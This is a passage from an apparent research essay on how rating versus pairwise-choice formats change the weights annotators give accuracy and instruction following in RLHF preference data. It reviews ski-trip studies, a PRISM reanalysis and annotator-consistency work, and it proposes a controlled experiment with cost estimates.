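| Realistic (0–100) | 67 | 61 | 53 | 74 | 51 | 52 |
| Confident (0–100) | 63 | 57 | 43 | 59 | 51 | 51 |
| Easy (0–100) | 58 | 49 | 39 | 50 | 47 | 37 |
| Interesting (0–100) | 57 | 56 | 55 | 54 | 52 | 59 |

In the first study, the top attribute should have had 36% of the weight. It got about 33% in both choices and ratings, and 53% in matching. Scale compatibility predicts the matching result, because students answered in the units of that attribute. The top attribute got slightly too little weight in choices, whereas prominence predicts too much, but the shortfall could be chance. In the second study, it got more weight in choices (about 33%) than in ratings (28%), but that difference wasn't reliable either.

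Choices and ratings also gave the three most important attributes weights that were too similar. A gap of 10 percentage points between two of the company's weights shrank to about 7 in the first study and 6 in the second. Huber and colleagues suggest that students who saw several bars saved effort by ignoring the differences between them. Most prominence experiments use only two attributes and have participants apply their own values, so either difference could also explain why the prominence effect was missing.

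The largest error in choices was negativity, or too much weight on avoiding the worst level of an attribute. In the first study, the step from the worst level to the middle one should have accounted for half of each attribute's value, but it accounted for about 70% in choices and 59% in ratings. Students may have rejected any trip with a very bad feature before looking at its other features. They were still most confident about their choices. Huber and colleagues simulated noisy answers and found that noise alone couldn't produce the negativity or the errors in attribute weights.

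Negativity could pass for prominence in AI data. In the Apollo pair, Response B's advantage is that it follows five instructions instead of three, which is in the upper part of the range. Response A's advantage in accuracy covers the whole range. With equal steps, going from three instructions to five is worth 40% of the full value of instruction following. With the negativity seen in the ski study, it is worth only 24% in choices and 33% in ratings. An annotator who gives accuracy a weight of 0.22 would then choose A and rate B higher:

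choice: A − B = 0.22 − 0.78 × 0.24 = +0.03

rating: A − B = 0.22 − 0.78 × 0.33 = −0.04

The annotator has the same attribute weights in both formats. Only the value of the steps within an attribute has changed. (In the second ski study, choices and ratings didn't differ reliably in negativity, so the gap may be smaller than this.)

### Annotators as agents

An annotator who follows a developer's guidelines is applying somebody else's values. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) uses the term "extension" for this role, in which annotators make the judgements that the system's designers would have made. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, whose developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a project like this, correct weights exist, and a format that departs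 from them introduces error.

But guidelines are seldom as precise as the company's bars. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many annotation protocols leave the criteria underspecified, especially when the annotators are experts. Even a guideline that ranks instruction following above accuracy doesn't specify how many missed instructions are as bad as one false statement. Annotators have to decide that themselves, and the response format could influence their decision.

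The ski trips were also easier to read than a text, because each was a short table with every attribute filled in. An annotator reading a text has to notice that Buzz Aldrin is in the wrong place. Huber and colleagues designed their task to isolate the last stage of judgement, when people already know the facts and the trade-offs and only have to express them. Their results are good evidence that the format needn't change the top attribute's weight much at that stage, but they provide no evidence about which errors people notice.

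### Estimating weights from real responses

Without known weights, researchers have to infer them from judgements. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* did this for PRISM, using 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Each person wrote an opening prompt, and up to four models answered it. The regression was

rating = α(conversation) + Σₖ βₖxₖ + μ(model) + π(position) + error

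Here xₖ is the amount of feature k in the response, and βₖ is its weight. The term α accounts for anything that raises or lowers all the ratings in a conversation, such as a generous rater or an easy prompt. The terms μ and π account for the effects of which model wrote the response and where the response appeared on the screen. The researchers measured twelve features and expressed each in standard deviations, so the weights are comparable.

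Length had the largest weight, at 5.6 rating points. Relevance to the prompt had a weight of 3.7, lists and headings 1.9, and coherence 1.6. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the rating by 2.1 points, and cautionary phrases made almost no difference.

The regression had no direct measure of accuracy, so it doesn't show that these people cared more about length than about facts. It used the number of numerals and capitalised words per 100 words as a stand-in for being "factual and informative". That count had almost no relation to how factual people thought a response was (a standardised coefficient of 0.01). Length predicted perceived factuality better (0.09), so some of length's weight may reflect perceived accuracy.

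The same problem affected the comparison with people's stated priorities. These matched their ratings when other participants' perceptions were used to measure the attributes, but not when text proxies were used. Combinations of all twelve features, chosen to predict people's perceptions, gave an intermediate result, with an average coefficient of 0.33. The match with perceptions disappeared when each priority was paired with perceptions of a different attribute, so it doesn't only reflect a general sense that some models are better.

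A difference between ratings and choices could be an artefact of the same kind. Suppose perceived accuracy is worth 10 points per standard deviation in both formats. An annotator who sees one response takes length as a sign of accuracy, so a response that is one standard deviation longer seems 0.3 standard deviations more accurate. When the annotator can check it against a second response, it seems only 0.1 standard deviations more accurate. An analyst who measured length but not perceived accuracy would find that length was worth 3 points per standard deviation in separate ratings and 1 point in comparisons, because the annotator had different evidence for accuracy, not different values.

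PRISM can't show whether this happens, because participants didn't make a separate choice; the "chosen" response was the one they had rated highest. But the reanalysis helps in planning an experiment. People differed in how much they valued length, which is another reason to use the same annotators for both formats. The weight of length was also higher for longer prompts and controversial topics, so both formats need the same prompts. With about six conversations per person, weights estimated from two halves of someone's conversations were almost unrelated (correlation 0.02), so researchers would need to pool many annotators or collect far more judgements from each.

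### Why more ordinary labels won't settle it

Collecting more comparisons of the usual kind would not solve the problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of choosing one response over another as

log-odds = η + β × Δ

where Δ is the difference in reward that the annotator would see after careful thought, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is any default, such as a preference for the response on the left. If annotators split evenly, the responses may be equally good (Δ near 0), or the difference may be large but hard to notice (β near 0). Xing proves that the choice probabilities alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults.

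Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A. If a false statement is harder to notice in one format than another, the formats could produce different rankings for the same reason, even if annotators value the same things in both.

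### An experiment that could decide

It is better to vary the attributes on purpose, as market researchers do in conjoint analysis, where they build products from attributes with set levels. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) explains that varying the attributes independently lets researchers estimate each attribute's effect separately.

For AI responses, accuracy could have three levels (no error, a minor error or a serious error), and each response could follow three, four or five of five instructions. Each attribute needs at least three levels to distinguish negativity from a change in the attribute's overall weight. Most comparisons would be conflict pairs, and the size of each advantage would vary. For example, a response with a minor error that follows all five instructions would sometimes be paired with an error-free response that misses one instruction, and sometimes with one that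 misses two. A few pairs with an obvious winner would show which raters were paying attention.

A language model could produce the versions. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues) uses such rewrites to measure how changing one attribute affects a reward model's score, and treats the rewrites as imperfect. An attempt to remove an error might also make the prose smoother. Researchers should therefore pass every version through the same rewriting step, including those that need no change, and have people who don't know the purpose check each attribute. They could also look for unplanned differences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extracts the features rewarded in preference data, without specifying them in advance.

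Each annotator would work in all four cells of the earlier design: separate ratings, joint ratings, joint choices, and separate accept-or-reject decisions. They would see a given pair in only one cell, so that comparing two responses doesn't influence their separate judgements of the same responses. The pairs would rotate across annotators so that every pair appears in every cell. Annotators can still serve as their own controls, because the analysis estimates weights from many pairs and doesn't require anyone to judge the same pair twice.

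Raters would judge a subset of pairs again a week later, half in the same cell and half in a different one. For any pair that switched views, they would make the separate judgements first. The repeats would provide the baseline that the earlier studies lacked.

Two further conditions would apply to random halves of the annotators:

- **A relabelled scale.** Half would see the seven points as words, from "very poor" to "excellent", instead of numbers. The question and the number of options stay the same, but "five out of five" no longer looks like a score.
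- **A required reason.** Half would write a sentence of justification before each answer, in all four cells. The analysis would use the labels and not the reasons, since Wu found that people readily explain choices they never made.

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) applies the principle of the relabelled scale to language models by changing only the scale and keeping the prompt fixed. A change in the average rating would not be enough to show that the weights had shifted. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), for example, different score formats raised or lowered models' ratings but left the order of the texts much the same.

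### The regression and what it would show

Let C be 1 when annotators choose, accept or reject, and 0 when they give a number. Let V be 1 when they see both responses, and 0 when they see one. The value of a response is then

value = b + (β₀ + β₁C + β₂V + β₃CV) × accuracy + (γ₀ + γ₁C + γ₂V + γ₃CV) × instructions

Here b is the prompt effect, and β₀ and γ₀ are the attribute weights in separate ratings. The other coefficients are format-by-attribute interactions, which measure how each weight changes with the type of answer and the view. A rating depends on the response's value through cutpoints, as in the model by Baur and colleagues. An accept-or-reject decision depends on whether that value passes the annotator's threshold, and a choice depends on the difference between the two responses' values. β₀ and γ₀ should be allowed to vary between annotators.

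Since noise also affects the size of the coefficients, the quantity to compare is accuracy's share of the total in each cell:

W = accuracy coefficient / (accuracy coefficient + instruction coefficient)

| Explanation | Expected pattern in W | Result that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Scale compatibility | Lower for numbers than for choices, in either view | Replacing numbers with words raises W in ratings |
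| Prominence | Higher in choices if accuracy is the prominent attribute | Guidelines that rank instructions first reverse the gap |
| Justification | Higher in choices if accuracy is easier to defend | A required reason raises W more in choices than in ratings |
| Evaluability | Higher when both responses are in view, whatever the answer | Supplying a fact-check removes the gap |
| Comparable and enriched attributes | Lower in choices | Annotators say they counted instructions but judged accuracy by impression |
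| Negativity | Depends on which levels the pairs use | Choices exaggerate only the step down to the worst level |
| Noise alone | The same in every cell | Formats contradict each other no more often than repeats in the noisier format |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. When accuracy is prominent, scale compatibility and prominence both predict a gap in the same direction, so the relabelled scale and a second set of guidelines are more useful for telling them apart than the size of the gap. The fact-check and the second guidelines would need extra groups, but these could be small if the first results clearly favoured one explanation.

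Suppose the more accurate response wins 60% of conflict pairs in one format and 65% in another. Detecting that difference four times out of five takes about 1,500 judged pairs per cell if the judgements are independent. Two hundred annotators judging eight pairs in each cell would provide 1,600. Separate evaluation requires two judgements per pair, so the total is 9,600 labels, or about $1,600 at the rate Bansal and colleagues paid in 2023. Testing whether a required reason changes the gap by 5 points takes about four times as many labels. Expert annotators for that larger test might cost ten times as much per label, or around $64,000 in total. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of collecting good preference data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

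### What developers can do in the meantime

A developer can have annotators score accuracy and instruction following separately, then combine the scores with stated weights, so that annotators don't have to make the trade-off themselves. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions because annotators may have a different role in each one. For example, a fact-checker provides evidence about accuracy, while a representative group might have the authority to decide what counts as offensive.

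This takes more work per response, and the weights must be defined carefully. "Accuracy counts for 70%" means little until the developer defines the worst and best levels. It is clearer to ask how many missed instructions would be as bad as one serious error. But that is a matching question, and the ski study suggests that people will give too much weight to the attribute they answer in, which here is missed instructions. Any minimum standard, such as rejecting responses with dangerous errors, has to be a separate rule.

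Separate scores don't remove every bias either. In PRISM, people perceived longer responses as more factual, so a developer who gives length zero weight may still reward it through the accuracy score. Checking facts against a source would help more than adjusting the weights.

Collecting both formats is useful even if only a small share of the data overlaps, because the overlap shows whether the formats differ enough to matter. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, but that advantage can disappear when each option needs its own rating. In the ski study, a rating took 11 seconds and a choice among three trips took 19, but rating all three would have taken 33. With unequal steps, rating all three would have taken 60 seconds, compared with 48 for the choice. Ratings provide more information than which option won,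 so the better format depends on what the developer needs. Pooling the two without checking for a difference is risky because, in Wu's experiments, systematic label errors did far more damage than random errors at the same rate.

If the formats do differ, a developer could extend the model by Baur and colleagues with a correction for each format:

reward in format f = shared reward + correction for f

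and penalise large corrections during training, so that they stay near zero unless the data require them. This needs overlapping prompts and attributes that vary independently. Without them, a correction could absorb a difference in prompts, annotators or attention, much as Xing's defaults can absorb anything.

A developer that knows which weights it wants can also train annotators to apply them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare routes taken by a simulated vehicle. Showing people the quantities they should compare, or training them to follow a rule, brought their choices close to the intended rule. Rewording the question worked only in some settings. When people applied their training to a new domain, they failed to follow one of the rules, which the researchers say may have been due to fatigue.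 Annotators move between essays, code and medical questions, so they might need to practice a rule for weighing accuracy in each.

### Whether there are true weights to find

All these remedies are harder to judge when there is no right answer, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often the case. They divide annotations into four types: genuine preferences, preferences people construct on the spot, errors caused by the task, and answers from people who have no view. They want developers to identify the type before deciding how to combine the labels.

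For the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request about overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

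They use that last result to argue that inconsistency isn't random noise, since inconsistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering by consistency may therefore favour strict annotators, whether or not their views are more genuine.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a better noise model could handle the inconsistency. They reply that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on context, and that a single noise distribution hides the difference. They concede that many comparisons between clearly better and worse responses probably reflect stable preferences, and that nobody has yet shown that their filtering improves a reward model.

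The proposed checks would miss the problem that matters most for response formats. Suppose an annotator always considers instruction-following when rating responses and always puts accuracy first when choosing between them. This person gives the same answers a week later, even if the prompts are reworded or reordered. Both sets of answers would pass as genuine preferences, even though they contradict each other. The checks would also need to compare answers across formats.

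Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but other work explains the problem differently. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreements between annotators can reflect real preferences, and that the failure comes from averaging several valid judgements into a single reward. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further than Ghafouri and colleagues, arguing that people form preferences through interaction with AI systems, so there is no fixed target to measure. Xing, by contrast, assumes that there is one, the judgement that the developer wants a person to make after considering all the relevant evidence.

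Coyne's distinction is useful here because the best format depends on whose weights the developer is trying to learn. If annotators stand in for the designers, the designers can state their weights, and the best format is the one that reproduces them most accurately. If annotators provide evidence about facts, the developer can check sources to see whether Michael Collins stayed in lunar orbit, but not to determine how much getting that fact right should count relative to following formatting instructions.

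Choosing a format is hardest when annotators have the authority to decide for themselves which response is better. Neither their ratings nor their choices can then be wrong by the designers' standard, and a developer who picks one format partly decides the outcome. The developer could instead show annotators the pairs on which their ratings and choices conflict and ask which answer they stand by. This would let the annotators decide, but it is also a choice between two options, so it may favour the same attributes as pairwise choices do.
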